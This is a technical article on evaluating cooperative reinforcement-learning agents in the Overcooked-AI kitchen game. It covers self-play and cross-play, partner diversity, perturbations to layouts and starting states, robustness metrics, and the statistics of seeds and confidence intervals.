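# Testing the robustness of cooperative reinforcement-learning agents in Overcooked with changed kitchens and starting states

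## The Overcooked kitchen game as a test of coordination

Overcooked-AI is a two-player cooking game for research on cooperative reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error to increase a shared reward. It is a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked* (2016). Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built it to study how well trained agents work with people. It has since become a standard test of zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a new partner without practicing together first. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, report that more than 700 papers have studied zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, and that almost all of them vary the partner but not the kitchen.

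### The rules, and one soup from start to finish

The kitchen is a grid seen from above. Two cooks walk on the floor cells. The other cells hold counters, pots, onion dispensers, dish dispensers and a serving hatch, where finished soup leaves the kitchen. At each time step, both cooks act at once, each taking one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or interact. The effect of "interact" depends on what the cook faces and holds. For example, an empty-handed cook facing an onion dispenser takes an onion, and can then drop it into a pot by facing the pot and interacting again. Each cook and each counter can hold only one item at a time.

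Three onions fill a pot, which then cooks for 20 steps by itself. A cook with a dish can take the soup out and carry it to the hatch, and each soup served there adds 20 points to the cooks' joint score. The total reward in an episode is called the return, so a standard 400-step episode with eight soups served has a return of 160. During training, researchers often add small bonuses for useful acts such as putting an onion in a pot. Carroll and colleagues gradually reduced theirs to zero.

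Under HumanCompatibleAI's *Instructions* for human players, two cooks cannot stand in the same cell. If both try to enter one cell at the same step, neither moves, according to *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024). Even walking therefore requires coordination. If two agents' policies (the learned rules by which they choose actions) keep choosing the same blocked move, the agents will stay stuck until the episode ends. Both agents see the whole kitchen, including the contents of every pot, but neither can see what the other will do next.

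Cramped Room, one of the original kitchens, is small enough to follow by hand. *Grid & Layouts*, a documentation page for the grid-game library CoGrid, shows it as four rows of characters. C is a counter, U the pot, O an onion dispenser, = the dish dispenser, and @ the serving hatch. Blank spaces are floor.

```
CCUCC
O   O
C   C
C=C@C
```

Suppose that a cook works alone and starts just below the pot with empty hands. Moving towards a counter or a dispenser only turns the cook to face it. To add an onion, the cook goes left, interacts to take it, goes right, turns up and interacts to drop it in the pot, which takes five steps. After three onions and 15 steps, the pot begins to cook, which takes 20 steps. The cook uses five of these to fetch a dish, by going left and down, interacting, and returning right and up, and then waits for the other 15. The cook interacts once to move the soup into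 the dish, then goes right and down and interacts to serve it. Each soup takes about 39 steps, so a lone cook who repeats the routine would serve about ten in 400 steps, for a return near 200.

Cooks can reach the pot from only one floor cell in this kitchen, so every onion and every soup passes through that cell. A second cook can help by carrying onions from the other dispenser, fetching the dish in advance and standing ready with the next onion, but only if each cook leaves the cell when the other needs it.

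Versions of *Overcooked* do not all use the same rules. In CoGrid's version, soup cooks for 30 steps, agents have seven actions and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used tomatoes instead of onions, which does not affect play. They also ran episodes of 540 steps between agents and 300 steps with people, which changes the total returns. Anyone who compares returns across papers has to check these settings first.

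### The five original layouts

A layout is the fixed arrangement of a kitchen's floor, counters, pots, dispensers and hatch. Carroll and colleagues designed five, most of them to pose a particular difficulty, and later work has mostly used the same five.

Cramped Room and Coordination Ring both test whether the cooks can avoid collisions. In Coordination Ring, the floor is a loop of eight cells around a central counter. The onion dispensers are at the bottom left and both pots are at the top right, so the cooks have to travel between opposite corners. They stay out of each other's way if they walk around the loop in the same direction, but meet head-on if they walk in opposite directions. Neither direction is better, so the choice is a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to divide or time the work that works only if both partners follow it.

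Counter Circuit is a larger ring with narrow passages. Each cook can make soup alone by carrying everything around the loop. Strouse and colleagues explain that a pair does better when one cook sets onions on the central counter and the other picks them up beside the pots. This shortcut works only if the partner takes the onions, since an onion left on the counter earns nothing.

The other two layouts divide the kitchen into two rooms with a cook in each. In Asymmetric Advantages, both cooks can make and serve soup, but over different distances. The left room has a nearby hatch but onions far from the pots, while the right room has onions next to the pots but a distant hatch, so it makes sense for the cook on the right to fill pots and the cook on the left to serve. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this layout as rewarding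 stable specialisation. In Forced Coordination, one cook has the onions and dishes and must pass them across a counter to the other, who has the pots and the hatch. Neither can serve a soup alone, so the return is zero if either cook is idle.

In a two-room kitchen, an agent's starting position determines its job. Carroll and colleagues repeated their simulated tests with the starting positions swapped, and the swap mattered most in layouts such as these two.

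### The game in symbols

Zhang and colleagues write Overcooked as a two-player cooperative Markov game,

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R, \rho_0, H \rangle .$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, each a full description of the kitchen at one step, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, the same six for both cooks. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the two actions; "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters. $R$ is the reward, 20 when a cook serves a soup and 0 otherwise, and the single $R$ for both players makes the game cooperative. $\rho_0$ is the probability distribution of the starting state, and $H$ is the number of steps. For two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the expected return is

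$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2; \rho_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\right],$$

where the first state $s_0$ comes from $\rho_0$, each action comes from its player's policy, and each later state comes from $\mathcal{T}$.

Zhang and colleagues then treat every kitchen as the same game with a different starting-state distribution $\rho_0$. They can do this because the state includes the kitchen's layout. Write a state as $s = (\ell, x)$, where $\ell$ is the layout and $x$ is everything that can change during play: where the cooks stand and face, what they hold, and what lies on the counters and in the pots. No action changes the layout, so $\ell$ stays fixed under the transition function $\mathcal{T}$ throughout the episode, and $\rho_0$ alone determines the kitchen.

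The usual experiment puts all of the probability on one pair, $(\ell_0, x_0)$, which is a fixed kitchen with two fixed starting positions and nothing yet cooked. A test with a changed starting state moves the probability to $(\ell_0, x_1)$. A test with a changed layout moves it to $(\ell_1, x_1)$, where $x$ usually has to change as well because the cooks must start on open floor. Either change is a perturbation, a deliberate change made to test a policy that trained without it. In the implementation behind *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a layout specifies the agents' starting positions along with the counters and pots, so a tester who loads a "new layout" may have changed both the kitchen and the starting state.

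Changed starts and changed kitchens share the same notation, but they differ in whether the policy could have encountered the test states during training. A changed start in the old kitchen may have occurred partway through a training episode. No sequence of actions leads from one kitchen to another, so a policy trained in a single kitchen has encountered none of the states of a new one. The policy's state coverage is the share of test states that also occurred in training. A change of rules, such as 30 cooking steps instead of 20, alters $\mathcal{T}$. A change of partner replaces $\pi_2$ and leaves $\rho_0$ unchanged.

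### How researchers train and pair the agents

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with a copy of itself. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes $J(\pi, \pi; \rho_0)$. The term is also used in testing, where a self-play score is the return of a policy paired with its own copy or with the partner it trained with.

Cross-play pairs policies that were trained separately, usually by the same method but with different random seeds, which determine the network's initial weights and the random events in training. The cross-play score is $J(\pi_i, \pi_j; \rho_0)$ for $i \neq j$. Suppose half of all training runs in Coordination Ring produce clockwise policies and half produce anticlockwise ones. Every policy does well with itself, but about half of the cross-play pairs collide. The usual measure of this loss is the SP–XP gap, the average self-play score minus the average cross-play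 score.

Behaviour cloning imitates people by training a network on recorded human games to predict, from the state, which action the person took. This is ordinary classification and involves no reward. A clone can serve as a training partner or, in a test, as a stand-in for a person, called a human proxy. A small error can lead the clone into a situation that no recorded player was ever in, where its predictions are little better than guesses. The clones of Carroll and colleagues sometimes repeated one action forever, such as walking into the other cook, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place.

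Population training gives the learner many partners. If $\mathcal{P}$ is a distribution over partner policies, the aim becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi, \pi'; \rho_0)\right].$$

Much depends on where the partners come from. Carroll and colleagues trained three agents together and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best, using slightly altered training settings. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents in random pairs. But agents that learn together for a shared reward tend to settle on the same way of playing, and when they do, the population offers little more variety than one agent.

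Fictitious co-play (FCP), which Strouse and colleagues introduced, avoids this by training the partners separately from the learner. In the first stage, 32 agents each learn alone in self-play from different seeds, so they can develop different conventions. The researchers keep three checkpoints, or saved copies, of each agent: one from the start of training, one from when it earned half its final reward, and one from the end. The early copies serve as unskilled partners. In the second stage, a new agent trains with all 96 copies. The copies no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

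The early copies mattered most. With a human proxy, FCP agents and their partners averaged 10.6 deliveries per episode, compared with 4.7 for agents trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Larger pools helped up to about 32 agents and hardly at all beyond that. Strouse and colleagues also had 114 people play with the agents, and teams with an FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with agents from self-play, from the co-trained population or from training with a human clone. All of these tests used the five familiar kitchens, because FCP varies the partner $\pi'$ but not the distribution of starting states $\rho_0$.

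### The 2019 experiments

Carroll and colleagues wanted to know whether agents that excel with one another also work well with people, and whether data on human play helps. They recorded pairs of people playing on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. After discarding poor games, they kept 12 to 17 per layout, each about 1,200 steps long. They split these games in half and trained a behaviour clone on each set. One clone was available for training agents, and the other, the human proxy, was kept for the test.

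They then compared several kinds of agent, with a separate one for each layout. Some learned by self-play, some in the population of three, and some with the first human clone as their partner. On every layout except Forced Coordination, this third kind started in self-play and gradually switched to the clone, because agents that began with a competent clone tended to let it do the work. The researchers also tested the clone itself, which simply imitated a person. They trained another agent directly with the human proxy, an advantage no real agent would have, to see how well an agent could do.

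Each agent played 100 games of 400 steps with the proxy, and the researchers repeated the training with five seeds. The self-play and population agents earned excellent returns when paired with themselves. With the proxy, they lost a large part of those returns and struggled to match even the plain imitation agent. Human clumsiness explains only some of this loss. A weak partner lowers what any team can earn, but the agent with direct access to the proxy did far better with the same partner. Agents trained with the other clone came closer to that agent's returns.

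The test with people showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Sixty participants each played all five layouts with one kind of agent. The agents trained with a human clone earned more than both the self-play agents and the population agents in three layouts, and about as much as the better of those two in the remaining layouts. Across layouts, the kind of agent had a significant effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the clone-trained agents earned more than both the self-play agents (p = .01) and the population agents (p < .01).

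The comparison with self-play is less secure than that p-value suggests. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games in which participants made no effort to cooperate and mostly got in the agent's way. When these games were included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = .06), while the advantage over the population agents remained significant. The clones used as a proxy for people played about as well as an average person in three layouts but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so a proxy score from either of those two is a poor guide to play with people.

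Carroll and colleagues raised a further doubt themselves. A human clone behaves more erratically than a trained agent, so its partner encounters more varied situations. The clone-trained agents may have benefited from that variety rather than from the clone's resemblance to a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because they had also tested a planning program. The planner computes its moves afresh in any state, so no state is unfamiliar to it, yet it also scored much lower with the proxy when it planned for an ideal partner. This is fair evidence that a wrong expectation about the partner can lower scores by itself, though it comes from only two layouts. It does not show how much of the learned agents' loss had the same cause, and *OvercookedV2* (2025) later concluded that the original game poses no meaningful challenge of zero-shot coordination. Carroll and colleagues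 also proposed a relevant experiment, which would train one agent on arbitrary layouts to see whether the wider range of states forces it to learn more general ways of cooperating.

### Why a partner unlike oneself is a problem

Self-play has produced champions at Go and other competitive games, but it fails here. Carroll and colleagues explain this failure with two tiny games in which the agent moves first and a person second. In the competitive game, the agent avoids the left branch, where a good opponent would hurt it, and goes right for an expected 3 points. When the person makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent goes left because a good partner would then bring the team 8 points. When the person makes a mistake, the team gets 1, the worst possible result.

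In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that has prepared for the strongest opponent is guaranteed a minimum score, and a weaker opponent can only raise that score. A shared reward gives no such guarantee, because training that maximises $J(\pi, \pi; \rho_0)$ puts no lower limit on $J(\pi, \pi'; \rho_0)$ for a different partner $\pi'$. Self-play builds in the assumption that the partner resembles the agent, because the agent's own policy chose every partner action during training. The policy need not represent this assumption explicitly.

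The failures that Carroll and colleagues observed fit this account. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot. People used both, so the agent would wait for a soup from the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, agents kept to one direction for a given part of the job and repeatedly collided with people until the person gave way. In Cramped Room, an agent with a fresh soup went right and then down to the hatch even when a person stood in the right-hand cell. Going down first would have taken one extra step. People learned to get out of the way, which may be why the self-play agents looked better with people than with a proxy that never adapts.

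Learning a fixed role can harm an agent as much as learning a fixed route. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with partners that do only part of the work. One partner fetched dishes and served but never touched an onion, so the agent had to fill the pot. Self-play agents put in no onions in 50 episodes and did almost nothing else, while an agent trained with the paper's own population method put in about five per episode. Another partner only loaded the pot, in a version of the game where someone also has to start it. Self-play agents with this partner fetched a dish about 22 times per episode and never got soup. FCP agents also stuck to plating, so training with a varied pool of partners does not guarantee a flexible agent.

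A policy can have all of these habits and still earn a high self-play return. That return shows that the policy can earn reward from one starting state, in one kitchen, with a partner that shares its routines, which a memorised sequence of moves could also do. The evidence that kitchens matter as much as partners is already strong. Zhang and colleagues found that methods that train in a single kitchen, including FCP, failed on 100 new ones. New kitchens are easy to make, since HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI* package lets users write layouts by hand or generate them by program. A robustness test compares $J(\pi, \pi; \rho_0)$ with $J(\pi, \pi'; \rho)$, changing $\rho$, $\pi'$ or both, to check whether the policy still cooperates when the kitchen, the starting state or the partner differs from training.

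## Designing the test: policies, partners and scores

The conclusions a robustness test can support depend on how many policies the tester trains, which partners and perturbations those policies face, and how the returns are scored. These choices are best made before any episode runs, because a tester who makes them after seeing the returns can easily, without meaning to, keep the perturbations that make a favoured method look good.

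### Policies, partners and perturbations

Most tests are meant to judge a training method, such as self-play or FCP, so each trained policy is one sample of what the method produces. Two runs can settle on different conventions, so the tester needs policies from several runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed an anecdote. The tester also decides in advance which saved copy of each policy to use, for example the last one, because picking the one that did best under the perturbations would inflate the score.

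Each policy can then play with five kinds of partner:

| Partner | What the pairing tests | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | Whether the policy can still do the job when its partner shares its habits | Two copies may follow one memorised routine |
| Another seed of the same method | Whether separate training runs learned compatible conventions | All seeds may have learned the same convention |
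| A policy from another algorithm | Whether the policy copes with habits that its own method rarely produces | A weak partner lowers any team's return |
| A human proxy | Whether the policy copes with an imitation of human play | The proxy may play worse than people do |
| A scripted partner | How the policy responds to one known behaviour, such as always walking clockwise | The result covers only that behaviour |

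A large pool of partners helps little if they all behave alike. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for generating and choosing test partners, compares the behaviour of its generated partners with that of human proxies and self-play populations in several Overcooked kitchens.

Each pair should also play with its starting positions, or seats, swapped. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) swaps them every other episode. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) pairs its agent with 12 held-out partners for five episodes in each seat, or 120 episodes in all. Its agents see only part of the kitchen, from their own viewpoint, which can make the seats unequal. Separate scores for each seat are worth keeping. A policy that earns 180 in one seat and 60 in the other has learned only one of the two jobs, but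 it has the same mean as a policy that earns 120 in both.

Robotics offers a good model for the perturbations. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested six policies that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Before running any of them, they drew ten starting states for each of 40 tasks and assigned specific disturbances to each state, then used the same list for all six policies. An Overcooked tester can do the same with a saved list of starts and kitchens. The list should contain only starts that the rules allow and kitchens in which the cooks can reach everything they need, so that a return of zero reflects the policy and not an invalid test.

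These choices determine how many episodes the test needs. Ten policies make 100 ordered pairs, 10 that match a policy with its own copy and 90 that match two different policies. With 100 starts per pair, one kitchen takes 10,000 episodes. Repeating a start is useful only if something varies between episodes. The standard game is deterministic, so two policies that always take their most probable action will play the same start the same way every time, and 500 such episodes give no more information than one.

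### Changing the partner and the kitchen separately and together

A test that changes the partner and the kitchen at once cannot show how much each change costs. A two-by-two design runs the same policies in all four combinations. The returns in this example are invented:

| | Familiar kitchen | New kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar partner | 200 | 120 |
| New partner | 150 | 40 |

The new partner alone costs 50 points and the new kitchen alone costs 80. If these losses simply added up, the team would earn 200 − 50 − 80 = 70 when both change. It earns 40, so the combination costs another 30 points. This could happen if a policy can recover from a partner's unexpected move in a kitchen where it has practised, and can find its way around a new kitchen with its own copy, but cannot do both at once. In symbols, the extra effect is

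$$I = J_{\text{both}} - J_{\text{partner}} - J_{\text{kitchen}} + J_{\text{neither}} = 40 - 150 - 120 + 200 = -30 .$$

If the new partner was trained with the same method but a different seed, $I$ also measures how the SP–XP gap changes between kitchens. The gap is 50 points in the familiar kitchen and 80 in the new one.

The prediction of 70 assumes that each change takes away a fixed number of points, but each might instead take away a fixed proportion. The new partner leaves 75% of the return and the new kitchen leaves 60%, so together they would leave 45%, or 90 points. A combined return of 40 is below both predictions, but a return of 80 would be above the first and below the second, so the tester has to choose between the two assumptions beforehand. Adding the point losses can also give meaningless predictions when the losses are large. Separate losses of 120 and 140 predict a return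 of −60, which is impossible in the standard game, and even a team that served nothing would score above it.

Some of the 80-point loss in the new kitchen may be due to the kitchen rather than the policy, since the kitchen may allow fewer soups. The score of a policy trained in that kitchen can serve as a reference.

Averages can also hide what happens at individual starts. Suppose that each of two changes, applied alone, causes failure at 25 of 100 starts. If the same 25 starts fail both times, the other 75 succeed under either change. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, only 50 do. Each change has a 75% success rate in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a record of the result at each start.

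Sawada and Kasahara kept such a record. They applied six disturbances to each robot starting state, first separately and then together. The disturbances changed the camera, lighting, initial robot position, image quality, execution of movements and wording of the instruction. The robot succeeded from some starts under each disturbance alone but failed under the combination, while from others it failed under at least one disturbance alone but succeeded under the combination. When these two groups are about the same size, they cancel out in the average. In one such case, the average difference was not statistically significant, but 29.0% of the starts had changed outcome. For one policy under mild disturbances, 75% of the failures under the combination came from starts where it had succeeded under each disturbance alone.

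In Overcooked, the tester can do the same matching when changing the starting state and the partner, because the same start can be played with either partner. A new kitchen has no exact equivalent of an old start, so the tester can match only the policies and partners when the kitchen changes.

### What each score measures

**Mean return** is the average over all episodes, or over all starts if each start counts equally. It is easy to convert into a number of soups, but it does not show how the returns are distributed.

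**The SP–XP gap** for $n$ trained policies is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} J(\pi_i,\pi_i;\rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} J(\pi_i,\pi_j;\rho),$$

with the same distribution of starting states $\rho$ in both terms.

**Retention** is the return under a perturbation divided by the return without it, $J(\pi,\pi;\rho)/J(\pi,\pi;\rho_0)$. The same ratio can describe a change of partner. It allows comparisons between kitchens with different typical returns, but it becomes unstable when the original return is small. Averaging the retentions of several policies can also give a different result from dividing their total returns. If one policy falls from 200 to 100 and another stays at 20, their retentions average 75%, but their combined return falls from 220 to 120, a retention of about 55%.

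The gap and the ratio can rank the same results differently. *OvercookedV2* trained ten self-play agents per layout with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and ran 500 episodes for every pairing. The last column here divides its cross-play score by its self-play score:

| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 99% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 100% |
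| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 45% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 69% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 36% |

The drop in return from self-play to cross-play is largest in Coordination Ring, but the largest percentage drop is in Counter Circuit. Cross-play returns also varied widely between pairs. In Counter Circuit, the standard deviation was 57, almost as large as the mean of 59, and most pairs did poorly or failed completely.

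**The share of total failures** is the fraction of episodes in which the team serves no soup. **The mean of the worst tenth** is the average of the lowest 10% of returns. Both show failures that the mean hides. Suppose policy A earns 180 from each of 100 starts, while policy B earns 200 from 90 starts and 0 from the other ten. Both have a mean of 180, but B fails completely at 10% of starts and its worst tenth averages 0, whereas A never fails completely and its worst tenth averages 180. Ranking by median would put B ahead, by 200 to 180.

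Both scores can be misleading. If a changed start has a finished soup in the pot, a team can serve it, get stuck for the rest of the episode and still earn 20 points. To catch this, a tester has to count only soups served after that one. If actions are random, the lowest tenth of single episodes includes some ordinary starts with bad luck. Averaging several episodes for each start before ranking the starts reduces this error.

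A less drastic definition of failure requires a threshold. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) treat each starting state as a test case, which fails if the return falls below a threshold. They derive the threshold from the policy's own returns over randomly drawn starts, using either the mean minus two standard deviations ($\theta = \mu - k\sigma$ with $k = 2$) or a low quantile, the value below which a small fixed share of the returns falls.

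With the first version, policy B has a mean of 180, a standard deviation of 60 and a threshold of 60, so its ten zero-return starts count as failures. Suppose a third policy earns 0 from 20 starts and 200 from the other 80. Its mean is 160 and its standard deviation is 80, so its threshold is 0. No return is below 0, so this policy is recorded as having no failures, even though it breaks down twice as often as B. A quantile threshold gives every policy about the same failure rate by construction. That suited Gross and colleagues when they compared methods of finding bad starts, but it cannot be used to tell which policy fails more often. A comparison of Overcooked policies needs one fixed threshold for all of them, such as zero soups or half the standard return.

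A threshold on the return cannot identify the cause of a failure. Gross and colleagues use "coordination failure" only when the agents make incompatible choices, not when one agent could not act well even alone. They acknowledge that a low return can result from either problem.

### Why ten seeds do not give 90 results

The 90 ordered cross-play pairs from ten seeds are not independent, because each policy appears in 18 of them. A policy that never learned to fetch dishes would lower all 18 of its scores.

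The error from ignoring this can be large. The standard error of a mean, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true value, is $s/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent results with standard deviation $s$. In Coordination Ring, *OvercookedV2* reports a cross-play standard deviation of 72. Treating the 90 pairs as independent gives $72/\sqrt{90} \approx 7.6$. Suppose instead that the differences come entirely from individual policies, so that each one adds a fixed amount $u_i$ to the return of any pair it joins:

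$$J(\pi_i,\pi_j) = \mu + u_i + u_j .$$

The variance of a single pair is then $2\sigma_u^2$, and the variance of the mean over all pairs is $4\sigma_u^2/n$, where $n$ is now the number of policies. With ten policies, the standard error is $72\sqrt{2/10} \approx 32$, about four times the first figure. Real policies do not follow this model exactly, since some of the variation depends on how well two particular policies work together, but the first figure is clearly too small.

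The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can handle the problem if it resamples policies instead of pairs:

1. Draw ten policies from the ten with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Collect the returns of all pairs among the drawn policies, leaving out any pairing of a policy with its own copy.
3. Compute the mean, and repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times.
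4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means as the confidence interval.

Sawada and Kasahara applied the same principle by resampling whole tasks, keeping all ten configurations of each task together. To measure the effect of a perturbation in Overcooked, the tester likewise keeps each policy's results together and resamples the changes policy by policy. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) makes this kind of paired comparison between methods, using the same 50 seeds for each.

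*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default because it assumes little about the data, though it usually needs more runs to give a narrow interval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that with few runs, the simple percentile version used in step 4 worked better than a version that also corrects for bias and skew. It also found that estimating the score on a single task takes many more runs than estimating an average over tasks. Averaging is awkward for Overcooked, however, because it would combine a gap of 2 on one layout with a gap of 118 on another.

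No method of analysis makes up for very few seeds. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, found that bootstrap intervals from small numbers of seeds often missed the true value. It called for at least 100 seeds per combination of algorithm and environment, which would take 20 to 50 times more computing. Few Overcooked studies could run that many, so intervals from five or ten seeds are best read as rough. Running extra episodes does not solve the problem, because it only measures the existing policies more precisely.

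Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. When none of its 50 seeds succeeded at a task, *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* gave a 95% interval of 0% to 7.1% for a new seed's chance of success. The same formula, the Wilson interval, gives 0% to 28% when an outcome occurs in none of ten seeds. So even if none of ten trained policies breaks down completely, more than a quarter of training runs could still produce one that does.

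Testing many combinations also risks false positives. Five kitchens, five kinds of partner and five scores make 125 comparisons, and two equally good methods would appear significantly different in about six of them at the 5% level. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids this problem, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes statistical corrections for the rest.

### When high cross-play is misleading

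Training runs in Coordination Ring need not split evenly between clockwise and anticlockwise policies. If a run produces a clockwise policy with probability $p$, two separately trained policies agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is about 90% when $p = 0.95$. If $p = 1$, all seeds learn the same convention and the SP–XP gap disappears, even though each policy may still do just as badly with a partner that walks the other way.

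A small gap can also have a harmless cause. *OvercookedV2* attributes the tiny gaps in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages to how few high-scoring strategies these kitchens offer. Separately trained agents therefore rarely put each other in unfamiliar situations. Pairing policies from different algorithms can help decide between the two explanations. If a kitchen has only one good way of working, other algorithms should find it too, and the mixed pairs should do well. If the method merely favours one of several good conventions, returns should fall when its policies are paired with those of a method that favours another.

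A mixed score is hard to interpret without the scores that each algorithm's policies earn with one another. If algorithm A's policies earn 200 with one another, B's earn 190 with one another and mixed pairs earn 90, the two groups work well separately but not together. If B's policies earn only 100 with one another, the same mixed score may simply mean that B's policies are bad at the task. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports cross-play with unseen seeds and unseen methods, along with grids that show the score of every pair of seeds. These grids show whether a middling average comes from pairs that all score about the same or from a mix of high and low scores.

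High scores across algorithms are not conclusive, because two algorithms that train from the same start with the same bonuses may learn the same convention. A partner scripted to break the suspected convention is a more direct test.

### Retention with an unreliable partner

A tester can also make a familiar partner less reliable. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* to compare three kinds of agent. The first kind computes a Nash equilibrium at each step, a pair of strategies in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own. Cooperative games often have several equilibria, and a tiny error in the estimated rewards can switch the computation from one to another. The second kind uses a quantal response equilibrium, in which agents choose better actions more often than worse ones,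 so small errors cause only small changes in behaviour. The third kind uses a risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium (RQRE), in which each agent also prepares for its partner to behave worse than expected.

After training, the researchers gave the partner's chosen action at each step a probability $\delta$ of being replaced by one fixed action, such as moving in a particular direction. Retention is $R(\delta)/R(0)$, where $R(\delta)$ is the return at noise level $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.3$, RQRE agents with moderate risk aversion kept 60–80% of their return. Nash agents, risk-neutral agents and RQRE agents at higher settings of the risk parameter kept less than 40%.

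This large difference rests on narrow evidence. Gonzales and colleagues trained with one seed, only in Cramped Room, with episodes of 100 steps, in which a lone cook could finish just two soups. They averaged 200 episodes at each noise level, so the scores of these particular policies are fairly precise, but a second training run might give a different ranking. The kind of noise also matters. A partner that keeps drifting in one direction disturbs some routes more than others, so a policy might do well because its route happens to avoid the drift. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced some of every cooperating agent's actions with random ones, using eight seeds and confidence intervals, on tasks scored by win rate. Its method beat a standard one when the replacement probability was 0.1 or 0.2, but the advantage was no longer significant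 at 0.4, where performance was severely degraded.

High retention also does not imply a high return. Gonzales and colleagues ran the same test on a version of Stag Hunt with two agents. Each earns 4 points if both hunt a stag and 2 if both hunt a hare, but an agent that hunts a stag alone earns nothing. The most risk-averse agents settled on hares and kept most of their return under noise. But that return was only about 20, compared with about 60 for teams that hunted stags, so a stag-hunting team could lose half of its return and still earn more.

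The paper's definition makes an agent risk-neutral as the parameter $\tau$ approaches zero, but its account of the experiments describes agents with low $\tau$ as more risk-averse, so anyone reusing the risk setting should check the code.

Gonzales and colleagues also paired agents from different algorithms. At moderate risk levels, the RQRE agent earned about two to three times as much reward as its Nash partner. But both agents receive the same reward for each delivery, so one can earn more than the other only through the training bonuses, and the comparison measures which agent did more of the work that earns them. A better measure of cooperation would be how many soups mixed pairs served compared with pairs trained with the same algorithm.

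### Whether one kind of robustness carries over to another

A policy that tolerates an unreliable partner might also cope with other disturbances. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a large scale, though not in Overcooked. Their 18 tasks involved robot hands, groups of small drones, traffic signals and voltage control in power grids. They trained 3,060 models, one for each combination of task, five seeds and 34 variants of the training settings. They scored each model in 27 ways, for a total of 82,620 experiments, most of which are therefore repeated evaluations of the same models.

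The 27 scores consist of one without disturbance and two for each of 13 disturbances. Six disturbances corrupt what the agents observe, and six corrupt their actions. In each group, the corruption is random, chosen at each step to do the most harm, or learned by an adversary, and it affects either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly. The last disturbance changes physical properties of the environment, such as mass.

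Li and colleagues distinguish robustness from resilience. Robustness is the expected return while the disturbance continues. Resilience is the expected return when an episode starts in a state the disturbance produced but runs without the disturbance. In Overcooked, partner noise tests robustness in this sense, and a changed starting state is close to a test of resilience. Some policies recovered well from unusual states but failed under constant noise, and others did the reverse.

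Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not reliably predict robustness to another. Robustness scores correlated much less between the three groups of disturbances (observations, actions and environment) than within each group (F(2,153) = 9.53, p < .001), and the same was true of resilience (F(2,153) = 14.51, p < .001). Robustness to a small disturbance of all agents also did not reliably carry over to a larger disturbance of one agent (F(1,142) = 4.36, p < .05). These tests show only that the correlations differ between groups, not that the kinds of robustness are "uncorrelated", as the paper calls them. The p-values may also be too small, because the 153 degrees of freedom fit a count of 156 ordered pairs of disturbances, which would include every correlation twice and treat overlapping pairs as independent. The environment score is the worst of 50 sampled episodes rather than an average,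 which could itself weaken its correlation with the other scores.

The broad pattern is still a good reason to report Overcooked results for changed starts, kitchens and partners separately, instead of combining them into one robustness score. The ordinary return can't replace these results either. Across the 18 tasks, models that did well without disturbances also tended to do well under mild ones, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew more severe.

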